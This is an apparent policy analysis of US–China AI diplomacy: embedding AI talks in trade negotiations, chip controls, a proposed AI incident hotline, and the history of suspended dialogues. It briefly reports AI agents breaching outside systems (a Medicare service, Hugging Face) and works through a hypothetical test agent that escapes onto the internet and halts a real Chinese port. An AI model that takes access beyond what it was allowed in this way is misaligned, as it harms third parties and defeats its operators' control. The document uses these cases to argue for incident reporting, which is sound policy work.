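The best argument for holding the AI dialogue inside the trade talks is that Beijing left the trade and financial talks alone in 2022 when it stopped the climate talks over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. A government that wants to protest usually suspends talks it can do without. In any given month, it can easily do without talks on AI risk, but not a tariff negotiation. Combining the two could protect the AI dialogue by making it harder to suspend without disrupting the trade talks.

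After the Washington summit, Wang Zichen of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization said the emphasis on working-level contact and crisis mechanisms suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized", according to ABC News. That describes the intention fairly, but the AI dialogue will become more durable only if officials below the level of Bessent and He start to meet regularly, and there is no public sign yet that they have.

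### What the AI talks could lose

Trade negotiators make progress by exchanging concessions. A Chinese negotiator who wants lower tariffs may reasonably ask what the Americans will concede in return for a promise to report AI incidents. A measure that would benefit both countries then depends on an American concession, and, as in Sebenius's arithmetic, demanding too large a concession can prevent agreement.

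AI also has to compete with trade for the negotiators' time. If Bessent has one hour left with He, he will probably use it to discuss rare earths rather than the definition of a serious incident, because a shortage of the metals would quickly disrupt American factories, while nobody would notice the missing definition until an incident occurred. The Chinese report of the New York talks has only one sentence on AI, which suggests that trade may already be taking priority, although official summaries are a poor guide to how negotiators spend their time.

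Chips are also harder to exclude from a trade negotiation, where export controls are an ordinary subject. In Geneva, American officials could at least argue that the controls belonged elsewhere. In July, He used a video call with Bessent to complain about recent American trade curbs, according to Global Times. Fudan's analysts call chips the most consequential and easily verified test of both sides' sincerity in the AI dialogue. If Chinese officials think the same way, they will judge the AI talks partly by what Washington lets China buy.

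The AI talks may also end if the trade truce does. How much this matters depends on whether a quarrel over trade is more likely than one over something else, such as Taiwan. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a collapse of the truce and a crisis over Taiwan each have a 20% chance of happening in a given year. A separate AI channel might close in 30% of truce collapses and 80% of Taiwan crises. A channel inside the trade talks might close in 90% of truce collapses but only 20% of Taiwan crises, because Beijing would want to keep negotiating about trade. Ignoring years in which both shocks occur, each channel has a 22% chance of closing.

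If the chance of a trade collapse doubles to 40%, the embedded channel becomes much riskier than the separate one, at 40% against 28%. If the chance of a Taiwan crisis doubles instead, the separate channel is riskier, at 38% against 26%. My 20% guess would be the least reliable of these numbers in a severe crisis. A visit by an American politician might not affect the trade talks, but a blockade would bring sanctions, and the trade talks would probably stop along with everything else.

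As a compromise between embedding the talks and separating them, Bessent and He could approve a programme of work and leave technical officials to carry it out on their own calendar, in a different city if necessary. A missed trade round would then not cancel the technical officials' next meeting. They would still need the politicians' permission to meet, as the climate envoys did, but they would have less need to wait for a bargain on tariffs. MacCarthy and Schonander's proposal to leave chips and access to American models off the agenda would also be easier to follow in such a group than in the trade talks.

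### Chip restrictions three days before a summit

The best test so far came on Monday 16 November, when the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Trump was due to meet Xi three days later.

This was a serious provocation on the subject Chinese officials had complained about in Geneva. A Chinese company that can't import a chip can still rent one in another country and train a model on it. Bessent said afterwards that Washington had "curtailed" this remote access.

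Other disputes were under way at the same time. The United States had just signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. According to China News Service, when Mao Ning was asked on 16 November whether this would affect the summit, she objected to drawing ideological lines and forming exclusive "small circles" in AI, then said the two sides remained in communication about the leaders' meeting. She spoke before the working day began in Washington, so she was probably not responding to the new chip restrictions. There were also spying allegations involving Nvidia's then chief executive and a Chinese national. China's foreign ministry called them groundless, and Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe that company secrets had leaked. Bessent said Trump and Xi did not discuss the allegations.

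The summit went ahead, and Beijing did not make it conditional on withdrawing the restrictions. According to the American account, AI safety was one of the main subjects. This is evidence that the two leaders can talk about AI during a quarrel over chips, and it is stronger evidence than the May summit, when neither side was pressing the dispute as hard.

The meeting between presidents survived the restrictions, but it is not clear that the AI dialogue did. If no expert session took place in November, outsiders may never know whether the restrictions had anything to do with it. Beijing could have let the session slip to show its displeasure without putting the summit at risk.

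Beijing also had strong reasons to keep the meeting. Xi was hosting the annual summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, and a row with his most important guest would have spoiled it. The tariff cuts were unfinished and the truce was close to expiring. In September the two leaders had promised to support each other's summits, so a Chinese snub in November would have put the Miami meeting in doubt.

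The restrictions may have hurt China less than they would have in 2024. Nvidia's H200, the best chip that China may buy with a licence, has attracted few Chinese orders. Bessent said this was because China was trying to build its own chips, though he thought it was probably many years behind. He has an interest in making American policy look successful, but the Fudan analysts agree that China is moving to domestic suppliers. They report that Chinese chips made up more than 41% of AI chip shipments in China in 2025. The limit on renting probably mattered more, since renting gave Chinese companies access to better chips than they could buy.

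A crisis over Taiwan would be a much harder test. Beijing treats the island as a question of sovereignty, and it cited Taiwan as its reason for stopping the climate talks in 2022 and the nuclear talks in 2024. It has protested against chip controls since they began, but has not given them as the reason for suspending any of the channels described so far. In November, therefore, the AI talks faced a kind of shock that Beijing had tolerated before. The shock also came from Washington's economic policy, so the trade teams were the natural people to handle it. Bessent and He could discuss a chip rule, but they could do little about an American arms delivery or a Chinese blockade.

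Bessent can't fully control even the chip disputes, because the Commerce Department writes the rules. He had earlier spoken of differences over them between his department and that of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. After Shenzhen he played these down and said everyone was following Trump's instructions. Still, a different official would sign the next restriction, much as a politician other than Kerry decided to visit Taiwan.

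### Has either side paid for the talks?

A bargain over AI talks would most plausibly involve chips. During the May summit, Reuters reported that Washington had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200 chips each, or roughly 750,000 in all. The leaders agreed to start AI talks the same week, which could suggest a trade.

The rest of the evidence points the other way. Greer said that chip controls were "not a major topic" in the meeting. Trump first said the matter hadn't come up and then said it had, so his statements support neither view. Nvidia had delivered none of the chips by late May, and Stan found they were still not shipping in September. American rules gave the US government a share of the revenue and required the chips to pass through the United States for testing, which made Beijing worry about tampering. If the licences were a concession in return for the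 AI talks, China largely declined to take it up.

Washington then tightened the rules in November, three days before asking China for further progress on AI. If Washington had promised easier access to chips in return for talks, the change would have broken that promise, and Beijing would have had good reason to say so.

Bessent's reasoning also makes such a trade unlikely. In May he argued that China was interested in discussing guardrails because the United States was ahead, and he called it "of utmost importance" to stay ahead. If he believes this, he should expect that selling China the best chips in return for talks would weaken its reason to talk. But by making this argument, he also told Chinese officials that Washington wants them to remain behind, and many of them already suspected that this was the aim of AI safety.

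Taiwan's link to the AI talks is harder to judge. Trump has called the arms package he is holding back a negotiating chip, but there is no public evidence that he offered to withhold it in return for AI talks, and Taiwan does not appear in China's list of the September outcomes. The two could still be linked without a bargain. Beijing has been unusually willing to meet in 2026, and the delayed weapons must be part of the reason. If Trump releases them, the AI talks may suffer.

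### Should Washington talk at all?

Some Americans doubt that the talks are worth having in any setting. Kratsios supports dialogue, but he rejects anything that would lead to what he calls "a globalist scheme of control". Opponents of the talks can extend his worry by arguing that, although each meeting may look harmless, a shared definition of risk could become a standard, and a standard could become a limit on American companies that China would ignore.

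Trump himself gave them a stronger version in September, when he dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity as a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China compete. ChinaTechNews notes that Chinese officials and state-backed media had the opposite suspicion, calling warnings from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, fearmongering designed to help the United States. The two suspicions can't both be right about who benefits from caution, but they show how easily either government could explain a withdrawal to its own public.

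Opponents have a more practical objection to Bessent's plan to exchange best practices for testing models. Testers who explain what they look for may also reveal what they can't detect. As with the unofficial exchanges, the risk depends on the subject, so American officials would need to decide in advance what to withhold.

The talks also raise a concern about leverage. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said after the May summit that it would be "dumb" to sell the best American technology to a country that could copy it and move ahead. He was arguing against selling chips, not against talking. But people who share his view may fear that a president who wants the talks to succeed will loosen the controls to please Beijing. So far, Washington has done the opposite, tightening the controls while the talks were under way.

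Former officials answer that refusing to talk would leave Washington less well informed. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control official at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, told an Asia Society audience in July that dialogue is "how we get visibility into where China is going" with AI. Chow quotes her as calling dialogue a matter of self-preservation and asking whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Chu is hard to dismiss as naive about China because she spent years enforcing the controls that Beijing wants lifted.

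Her argument is a good reply to people who think that talking is a favour to Beijing, but it is less useful for persuading Beijing to keep talking. Chinese officials can read her remarks too, and a government that suspects its rival of looking for weaknesses will send people who know little or have instructions to reveal little. This was part of the problem with the 2023 nuclear talks.

The trade setting makes the problem worse. Bessent can learn useful things from He about how much China wants chips and how worried its leaders are about AI. But Bessent is unlikely to learn how Chinese laboratories test models before release or respond when an agent escapes, because the people who know do not usually attend the trade talks.

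## The AI incident channel: what would keep it working in a crisis

The incident channel is for emergencies that can't wait for the next round of trade talks. As of 6 December, neither government appears to have announced that the channel is working or who would answer it.

### What the public texts leave open

In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments each described the channel in one sentence. The White House announced that the two countries had "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's wording was nearly the same, and neither government defined an incident.

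Bessent proposed the channel in New York on 20 September as a way to report AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. He wanted the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency", according to an Al Jazeera article republished as Dominican Republic Post's *What's the US–China AI 'hotline' that Trump plans to pitch* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that chip export controls were not part of that discussion. Beijing did not say at the time whether it accepted the proposal, but it did so within a week.

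On 10 November Bessent described the channel differently, as a way for either country to promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its own models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). That description leaves unclear who should give the warning when an American company runs a Chinese model it has downloaded. It also covers only warnings from the country where the trouble began, although the affected country may notice first and want to ask what is happening.

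"Promptly" applies only to the sender, and nobody has said how soon the other side must reply. The military hotline set up in 2008 allows 48 hours for a reply, according to the Al Jazeera article. That would be far too long if an AI agent were loose in a power grid.

A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what should happen after an alert. Neither government seems to have published terms for the channel after the Shenzhen summit.

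The role of companies is another gap, as Lim and Kok (2026) also point out in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. A government can't warn Beijing about something a company hasn't told it. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise, and in July a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Australia's government did not hear about the Medicare breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

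### Seven ways to strengthen the line

Experts have proposed several remedies, and others follow from the failures of older channels. Most would help officials who want to communicate, but few would do much if a government has decided not to.

| Measure | What it could fix | What it would leave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Named duty officers | nobody is ready to answer | leaders order the officer not to answer |
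| Agreed message forms | slow drafting and unclear warnings | the receiver thinks the warning is a lie |
| Thresholds fixed in advance | officials hesitate over whether to call | a government hides an incident, or nobody foresaw its type |
| Routine tests | the line lapses, or its equipment fails | a government refuses to answer in a real crisis |
| Technical staff outside the trade teams | trade disputes take over, or nobody understands the message | leaders silence the staff |
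| A promise not to suspend the line | a government closes it in protest | the line stays open but nobody answers |
| A third-country backup | the direct link fails, or one side refuses direct contact | the message arrives late, or the receiver distrusts it |

Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at Tsinghua's CISS, proposed three of these to Lim and Kok: designated contact points, a way of classifying incidents, and emergency communication procedures. Sun thinks they would help clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis, when miscalculation is the main danger.

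**Duty officers** would address what went wrong in 2001, when nobody in Beijing was ready to speak. Lim and Kok recall that American officials also could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. An officer who can only take a message is of limited use, so each government would need to authorise its officers beforehand to acknowledge a warning, ask factual questions and wake a particular senior official. Even officers with this authority would not have helped in 2023, when China's defence minister refused the call.

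**Message forms** would let experts decide before a crisis what officials may disclose during one. Kyle Chan of Brookings has suggested starting cooperation with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive, EconoTimes reports. A short form is a good way to do that. It should be sent as text, because a written warning can reach a government that is refusing to talk.

The two sides also lack shared criteria for when an incident deserves a warning and how to respond to one, as Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. He fears that one side could misread a technical event as an attack. The easiest threshold to apply would probably depend on damage rather than on what a model can do, because both governments can recognise a stopped port but could argue for weeks about whether a model was "badly out of control". For example, each government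 could promise to report any AI agent from its territory that enters a port, power grid, hospital or military network in the other country without permission.

**Routine tests** would give the two governments the habit of talking that Kelly and colleagues want. Officers could exchange a test message every week and work through a fictional incident twice a year. A missed test would also reveal a problem before an emergency does. But skipping a test is an easy way to protest, so a frequently tested line might appear to break down more often than one that nobody tests.

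The channel would also need **technical staff**, which the Asia Society paper found the Geneva channel lacked. People from AI testing institutes and cybersecurity agencies could understand a warning and ask sensible questions about it. During a standoff, however, they would have to get the answer to military commanders quickly. If the two governments run this line separately from their military ones, a warning could sit in a technology office while officers elsewhere plan a response to what they believe is an attack. Every serious alert should therefore go to both the technical staff and the military.

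Nobody seems to have publicly proposed a **promise not to suspend** the line, although Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy has published an argument for maintaining communication on AI safety during wider rivalry. The promise could be one sentence keeping the line open even when other contacts stop. A public suspension would then be more embarrassing, since the government would be breaking its word about an emergency service, but the promise would do nothing about the quieter refusal China used in 2023. The system could make that harder by acknowledging each message automatically, so that nobody has to decide whether receiving it is a concession.

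A **third-country backup** also appears to lack a public sponsor. The nearest existing project is CATALINK. The Institute for Security and Technology, where Kelly's team works, is trying to build it as a resilient global communications system for preventing conflict. Better equipment would help if a cyberattack or a cut cable broke the direct link. A neutral government such as Singapore's could also pass on a message that Beijing would rather not accept from Washington. That government would learn about the incident, so both sides would have to trust it not to leak.

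### A port stops during a standoff

A hypothetical example shows how these measures would work together. American and Chinese warships are facing each other near Taiwan. Meanwhile, an American company is testing an AI agent meant to speed up freight through a simulated port. Somebody has left the test machine connected to the internet, and the agent gets into the real scheduling system of a container port on China's east coast.

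In Beijing time, the first hours might go like this:

- **02:00:** The agent reassigns the cranes, the scheduling system locks up and the port stops.
- **02:20:** The night shift realises that this is more than an ordinary fault.
- **04:00:** The port's security staff trace the intrusion to rented servers in the United States and tell the Chinese government. The military soon hears about it, because it might need the port in a war.
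- **07:00:** An engineer at the American company notices that the "simulated" port contains the names of real ships, and shuts the agent down.

For three hours, Chinese officials know that something in the United States has disabled one of their ports, while the American government knows nothing about it. To Chinese officials, the obvious explanation is that the United States is preparing to fight over Taiwan, since disabling a port would be a sensible first move.

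#### Who may call?

The company can't use a line between governments, and no published rule for the channel specifies which American office it should call. Without a practised procedure, the engineer might tell the lawyers, who would tell the chief executive, who would call an acquaintance in the administration. The White House, already busy with the standoff, would probably want to approve every word sent to Beijing. The warning might not go out until 15:00, 13 hours after the cranes stopped.

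China could ask for an explanation at 04:00. Bessent's description does not cover questions from the victim, but it should. If the Chinese duty officer sent the servers' internet addresses, American officials could ask the servers' owner who was renting them and perhaps stop the agent two hours earlier.

#### What can Washington say?

The first message could contain:

- the name of the port and the time the intrusion began;
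- a statement that a private company's test caused it and that no government ordered it;
- the time the company shut the agent down;
- the addresses it used and the stolen login that the port should cancel;
- the time of the next message.

This would tell Beijing little about the model beyond what the port's own records already showed. Washington could leave out the model's name, how the company trained it and what else it could do.

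The method of entry is harder to withhold. The port needs to know which flaw the agent used to fix it, but American ports may have the same flaw, and intelligence agencies on either side may be exploiting it. Washington could say in its first message which system to disconnect and explain the flaw after American ports had fixed it, though some Chinese officials would find the delay suspicious.

#### Why might Beijing think it is a trick?

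Beijing can learn very little from a bare denial, because a government that had deliberately attacked the port would also have good reason to blame a company's runaway agent.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese officials think there is a 50% chance of a deliberate attack. If an attacker and an innocent government were each 80% likely to send a denial, receiving one would leave the chance at 50%. Now suppose the message also identifies the stolen login and any other way back into the system, and the port's technicians confirm that cancelling the access works. An innocent government might still send such a message 80% of the time, but an attacker would give up working access during a standoff perhaps only 10% of the time. The chance of a deliberate attack then falls to about 11%.

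The useful parts of a warning are therefore the details that Chinese technicians can check and that an attacker would lose something by revealing. Even these are not conclusive, because an attacker might give up one route into the port while keeping another. A very early warning could also raise suspicion if it came from American intelligence rather than the company, because it would suggest that Washington was already watching the port's computers.

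#### What would practice change?

With a practised routine, the company knows whom to call and calls at 07:10. The American duty officer fills in the form and sends it at 07:40, without waiting for the president, because both governments have already approved the kinds of facts it contains. The Chinese officer has seen the form many times and knows which technicians can check it. If Chinese commanders are due to recommend a response at 09:00, they can take the warning into account, which they could not have done if it had arrived at 15:00.

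A record of accurate warnings about smaller incidents would also help, but only to a limited extent, because a government planning a war could send honest warnings for years so that the other side would later believe a false one.

Practice would mainly give China's leaders a reason to wait while the technicians checked the explanation. They would still not have to accept it, or even reply, and they might think that answering politely while American warships were nearby would look weak.

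### Would anyone want to send a warning?

Many officials would rather say nothing than send a warning, because they would be admitting that an American company lost control of its agent. Beijing could use the admission to demand compensation or punish the company. The letter of regret that China obtained after the 2001 collision is an uncomfortable precedent. A victim may also hesitate to ask for help, because it would reveal that its port was easy to break into. Harjani told Lim and Kok that a notification system was easily within reach for both countries, but questioned whether they would use it effectively. He also expected companies on both sides to keep pressing for an advantage.

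But both countries are exposed. Each has companies that run powerful agents, and each has ports that those agents could disrupt, so the country sending a warning today may need one tomorrow. Sun made this argument when he said that the mechanism did not require strategic trust, only an acknowledgement of "shared vulnerabilities". Edelman, the former American official, has similarly described the unofficial talks as taking place in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest" (Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026)). Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment called information sharing on AI threats "an obvious win for both sides".

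The channel may expose the United States more than China. Both of the 2026 break-ins mentioned above involved an American company. Chinese companies may have had similar accidents without disclosing them, but if American AI agents cause most of the known incidents, Washington will send most of the warnings. Beijing could then use those warnings as evidence that American AI development is reckless.

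During a standoff, though, the sender has a much stronger reason to call than the hope of a future favour. If Beijing mistakes the port accident for an attack, it may retaliate against American ships or ports, which would be far worse than the embarrassment of admitting the accident. The temptation to stay silent is greater in calm periods, when neither side is close to using force and the victim may never find out who was responsible. Governments therefore have the least reason to report the minor incidents that would give their duty officers practice.

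The two governments could make reporting less risky by agreeing that a warning is not an admission of legal fault and that they will discuss compensation later, through another office. Each could also promise not to publish the other's warnings for a fixed period, though neither could be certain the other would keep that promise.

The two governments could practice on incidents that are already public. Whenever an AI company disclosed that one of its agents had broken into an outside system, its government would send the completed form to the other capital the same day. This would reveal no secrets and would give the duty officers experience with real cases before they had to handle one during a standoff.

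## What closed channels and what kept them open

Four of the eight channels stopped for months or years: the climate talks, the military crisis lines, the nuclear talks and the Geneva talks on AI. The unofficial exchanges carried on, and neither government has disowned the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons. It is too early to judge the two channels agreed in September 2026.

| Channel | Purpose | Protection | Shock | Result | Length of break |
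| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unofficial exchanges, from 2019 | Let experts explore AI risks | Private money, neutral venues, no official status | Taiwan crisis, tariffs, travel limits | Kept meeting | No long break known |
| Climate talks, 2021–23 | Joint work on emissions | Washington declared them separate; envoys knew each other well | Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | China suspended them | 101 days until the presidents reopened them, 345 until talks in Beijing |
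| Military crisis lines, 2023 | Explain incidents quickly | Standing phone links | US shot down a Chinese balloon | China refused the call | Nearly 16 months until the defence chiefs met |
| Nuclear arms talks, 2023 | Reduce nuclear risks | No preconditions | Arms sales to Taiwan, by China's account | One round, then a halt | Over two years until quiet talks in 2026 |
| Geneva AI talks, 2024 | Discuss AI risks | Presidents' mandate, narrow agenda | No single event; chip controls in dispute | Lapsed after one meeting | 28 months until the New York talks |
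| Statement on nuclear weapons, 2024 | Keep humans in control of the decision to use them | Needs no meetings | Change of president, tariff war | Neither side has disowned it | None |
| AI dialogue, 2026 | Exchange views on AI's risks and benefits | Place in the trade talks | New chip restrictions | Leaders met; no expert session known | Unclear |
| Incident channel, 2026 | Warn of AI incidents | None published | None yet | Not known to be working | Not applicable |

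### Taiwan shocks and chip shocks

Beijing announced halts to the climate talks and the nuclear talks and blamed Taiwan for both. It has not blamed chip controls for any halt. Beijing is therefore likely to cite Taiwan when it breaks off contact, but disputes over Taiwan are a less reliable sign that it will do so. Naval officers from the two countries still met in May 2026, five months after Washington approved the potential arms sales to Taiwan that Kuo, Hart and colleagues discuss in *How to Ensure that $11 Billion in Potential Arms Sales* (2026).

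Earlier sales also had mixed effects. China's military suspended exchanges after Washington announced large sales in October 2008 and January 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts*. A $5.8 billion package in September 2011 drew furious commentary in the official press, but the two militaries held their regular consultative talks that year and the next.

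Kastner, Reed and Chen (2013), in *Mostly Bark, Little Bite*, asked why China usually answers American arms sales with temporary gestures, such as frozen military exchanges and postponed visits, when it had sanctioned France and the Netherlands for similar sales and both gave way. In their formal model, severe punishment satisfies nationalists at home and makes selling weapons more damaging for Washington. But if Washington sells anyway, it reveals a strong commitment to Taiwan, and Taiwan can then bargain harder with Beijing. Suspending a dialogue lets China protest with much less of that risk, which helps explain why channels are convenient targets.

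In October 2024, The Diplomat (2024) argued that China was increasingly separating Taiwan from its wider diplomacy. Yet the next month China's defence minister, Dong Jun, refused to meet US defence secretary Lloyd Austin because of US arms sales to the island.

The timing of Washington's arms sales may matter as well as their size. Presidents George W. Bush and Barack Obama both held back pending sales, then notified Congress of them all on one day. The Congressional Research Service reports criticism that the delays may have led Beijing to expect a change of policy and to demand more. Trump is now holding back weapons too, and releasing them all at once could shock Beijing more than the same sales spread over several years.

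### Who ran the channel and who needed it

When the United States and China have quarrelled, the channels they closed have usually been military. David Finkelstein, an American specialist on China's military, argued in China-US Focus' *U.S.-China Relations & National Security* (2011) that this was because both governments thought they lost almost nothing by suspending military contact. They had no large joint programmes to interrupt, only visits, discussions and port calls, and trade and political relations continued anyway. Some people in both capitals even approved of using military contact as a "pressure release valve".

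On this view, whether a channel stays open depends on how much each side would lose by closing it, regardless of who runs it. The climate talks fit this view because China suspended them even though civilians ran them. It spared the trade talks, which were arguably its own top priority, according to The Diplomat's *China Suspends Military Dialogues, Climate Change Talks With US* (2022).

Finkelstein could not imagine either government suspending economic contacts for long. But the main economic dialogue, begun in 2009, stopped under Trump, and the Biden administration had no plans to revive it, according to the South China Morning Post's *US-China economic talks ‘infinitely far away’ with ‘emphasis on competition over cooperation’*. The Carnegie Endowment noted that the first Trump administration also abandoned a dialogue on diplomacy and security in 2019. Including the AI dialogue in the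 trade talks may therefore protect it better against suspension by Beijing than by Washington.

If analysts infer that both sides valued a channel from the fact that it survived, their explanation is circular and no case could disprove it. A fair test needs evidence from before the shock that each side valued the channel. Kerry's public appeals provide some for the American side of the climate talks. There is much less for the Chinese side of most channels, because Beijing rarely says what it would miss if a channel closed.

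### Coming summits, and channels without meetings

A coming summit seems to protect lower-level contacts better than a recent one. For most of 2026, both governments had another leaders' meeting to prepare for, and they tolerated a good deal. Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, but Biden was about to leave office, and Dong refused to see Austin the same month. A coming summit doesn't guarantee protection, since China suspended the climate talks only three months before the presidents met in Bali.

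In a Cold War parallel, a spy dispute did not stop the American and Soviet leaders from meeting. In the summer of 1986, Washington and Moscow were arresting and deporting each other's accused spies. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, proposed a meeting in a letter of 15 September, at the height of the dispute, and he and President Ronald Reagan met in Reykjavik less than a month later. *Improving the Efficacy of Arms Control* (Nelson, 2013) describes how they nearly agreed to eliminate nuclear weapons but reached no deal because Reagan would not bargain away his planned missile defences.

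The Lima statement has lasted partly because it requires no meetings. That feature would do little to keep an emergency line working, since the military crisis lines don't require scheduled meetings either but still depend on somebody answering.

### A simple model of suspension

The model below is an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. A government is angry about something outside the channel and considers suspending it for T months. It does so if:

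**s + w·b·T > a·T + r**

- **s** is the value of the protest itself.
- **b** is what the other side loses each month.
- **w** is the weight the angry government puts on that loss, because it wants to punish the other side or gain leverage.
- **a** is what the angry government itself loses each month.
- **r** is the cost of repairing the channel afterwards.

Let s = 8, w = 0.5, b = 4, T = 6, a = 2 and r = 3. The left side is 8 + (0.5 × 4 × 6) = 20 and the right side is (2 × 6) + 3 = 15, so the government suspends the channel. If the government needs the channel more, so that a = 4, the right side rises to 27 and it keeps the channel open.

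A side that needs the channel may still suspend it briefly in protest. With a = 4, a two-month suspension is worthwhile, with a gain of 12 against a loss of 11, but a three-month suspension is not, with a gain of 14 against a loss of 15. The model therefore implies brief interruptions even when both sides need a channel.

Now suppose the other side becomes much more eager for the talks, so b doubles to 8. The left side rises to 32, and the government suspends for six months even with a = 4. The government acts on the loss it believes it is inflicting, so a diplomat who keeps saying in public how vital the talks are makes suspending them a stronger form of pressure, as Kerry may have done. The Congressional Research Service records that some Americans had the same worry about military contacts. They argued that officials gave China's military leverage by valuing the contacts so highly, and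 one option was to make fewer "eager requests".

That advice has a drawback. Neither side gains much by suspending a channel that neither seems to want, but neither hurries to schedule the next meeting. The Geneva talks lapsed in much this way. It would be safer to give the other side something it would miss if the channel closed.

The model can also represent a coming summit. If a suspension would spoil a visit that both leaders want, r might rise from 3 to 9. Even with a = 2, the comparison is then 20 against 21, and the government does not suspend the channel. This could explain the relative calm of 2026, and it implies that the calm may not outlast the summits.

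### What the model leaves out

The model treats each government as a single person with settled preferences, which leaves out domestic politics. In 1994 William Perry, then US defence secretary, set up a commission with a Chinese general to help convert military industries to civilian work. Members of Congress worried that the commission was assisting firms tied to China's military, and Perry closed it in July 1996. The Congressional Research Service's account does not describe the closure as a protest against China's actions.

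Leaders may also link issues for domestic reasons. Musgrave argues in *Entangling Alliances* (2010) that presidents in a divided government can use their control of the agenda to link issues or keep them apart, and so shape a negotiation to their own benefit. The model leaves out domestic politics, including legislatures, elections and events such as a Speaker's decision to visit Taiwan.

The model also assumes that the government knows its own losses. For an emergency line, a depends on a small chance of a great disaster. Suppose that lacking a working line in a crisis would mean a loss of 1,000, and that the chance of needing one is 0.4% each month. Then a is 4, and with the original numbers the government keeps the line open. If its leaders believe the chance is 0.2%, a falls to 2 and they suspend it. Nobody could measure the difference between those two chances, but it decides whether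 the line stays open. The model also leaves out the possibility that a government means its silence as a protest while its rival takes it as preparation for war.

### What larger studies have found

Nobody seems to have published a count of suspended US–China dialogues across all subjects. Military contacts have the best record. The Congressional Research Service's history, which runs to January 2015, includes these breaks:

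| Start | Who cut contact | Reason | Recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 1989 | Washington | Crackdown around Tiananmen Square | President Bill Clinton re-engaged in autumn 1993 |
| April 2001 | Washington, which then approved contacts case by case | Collision near Hainan | Regular defence talks resumed in late 2002 |
| October 2008 | Beijing | Taiwan arms sales | Defence talks took place in 2009 |
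| January 2010 | Beijing | Taiwan arms sales | In October China invited the US defence secretary to visit |

In this short list, the American breaks lasted longer than the Chinese ones, but the record ends before China's longer break in 2022 and 2023. In 1989 China complained about the loss of normal contact, and its defence ministry expressed "utmost regret", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry (2000).

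Even a good record can leave it unclear whether a quarrel closed a channel. The Diplomat (2018) writes that China severed all military contact for nearly a year in 2010. The Congressional Research Service says China suspended "some exchanges", and lists a round of consultative talks for that year. It lists no round for 1999, the year of the Belgrade bombing, or for 2001, the year of the Hainan collision. But it also lists none for 2003, though it records no comparable quarrel that year.

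Contact can also shrink without being cut off. The Carnegie Endowment counted 41 exchanges between the US and Chinese militaries in 2014 and fewer than 20 a year under Trump. Saunders and Ha conclude in *China's Military Diplomacy* (2025) that China's military contacts with other countries decrease or stop when relations are strained.

In *A Plum for a Peach* (2026), Shuxian Luo disputes earlier work which held that China dealt with Taiwan and North Korea's nuclear programme separately. Luo traces the period from 1993 to 2024 and argues that China puts pressure on North Korea when it feels reassured about American policy on Taiwan, and tolerates or shields North Korea when it does not. From 2002 to 2008, by this account, Beijing explicitly traded pressure on Pyongyang for American opposition to moves towards independence by Taiwan's leader. In April 2017 Trump declined a second phone call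 with Taiwan's president because Xi was helping with North Korea. In May 2022 China vetoed new UN sanctions on North Korea, three days after Biden said that the United States would defend Taiwan.

Luo's *Appendices for “A Plum for a Peach”* (2026) grade American assurance on Taiwan and Chinese cooperation on North Korea as high, medium or low. These grades depend heavily on judgement. For example, the $6.4 billion arms package of January 2010 is listed under high assurance, although China suspended military exchanges over it. A general worsening of relations could also explain both the American statements on Taiwan and China's softer line on North Korea. Still, Beijing seems to have done more on North Korea when it was satisfied about Taiwan, which suggests that linkage can help cooperation as well as destroy it.

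Two statistical studies bear on linkage between issues. Fuchs (2016), in *China’s Economic Diplomacy and the Politics-Trade Nexus*, found that China's leaders were 13.6% less likely to visit a country whose government had received the Dalai Lama, the exiled Tibetan leader, so the penalty was real but far from automatic. *Does Issue Linkage Work* examined European alliance negotiations from 1860 to 1945, including those that failed, and found that offers to link an alliance to trade substantially raised the chance of agreement. This gives some support to discussing AI within trade talks if the aim is to reach a deal, but it does not show that the resulting channel would survive a later trade dispute.

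*Turning Points in International Negotiation* (Druckman 2001) compared 34 negotiations on security, politics and economics. According to Nelson's summary, outside events affected security talks particularly strongly, but the sudden changes they caused helped negotiators agree. A shock can therefore lead governments to start serious talks as well as to abandon them.

Nelson's research on 43 arms control negotiations and agreements suggests that governments reach modest agreements more quickly and easily, but that agreements last longer when they contain a wide range of terms, such as inspections, notifications and data exchanges. If the same holds for AI, a one-sentence promise to set up an incident channel was a good first step, but a lasting agreement would need more terms. It may not hold, because arms control treaties limit things that inspectors can count.

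### The limits of eight cases

Eight cases are too few to separate this many explanations, especially when they overlap. In 2026 the leaders were meeting often, Washington was withholding weapons from Taiwan, and both sides wanted to finish a trade deal. Any of these could explain why contact continued. The cases are also linked. A single Chinese announcement in August 2022 stopped the climate talks and several military dialogues, so counting them as separate cases would overstate the evidence.

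These are also only the known cases. Officials may have kept some minor working groups going through every crisis since 2018 without making the news, and other groups may have ended just as quietly. It is hard to say which happened more often, so the bias could run in either direction.

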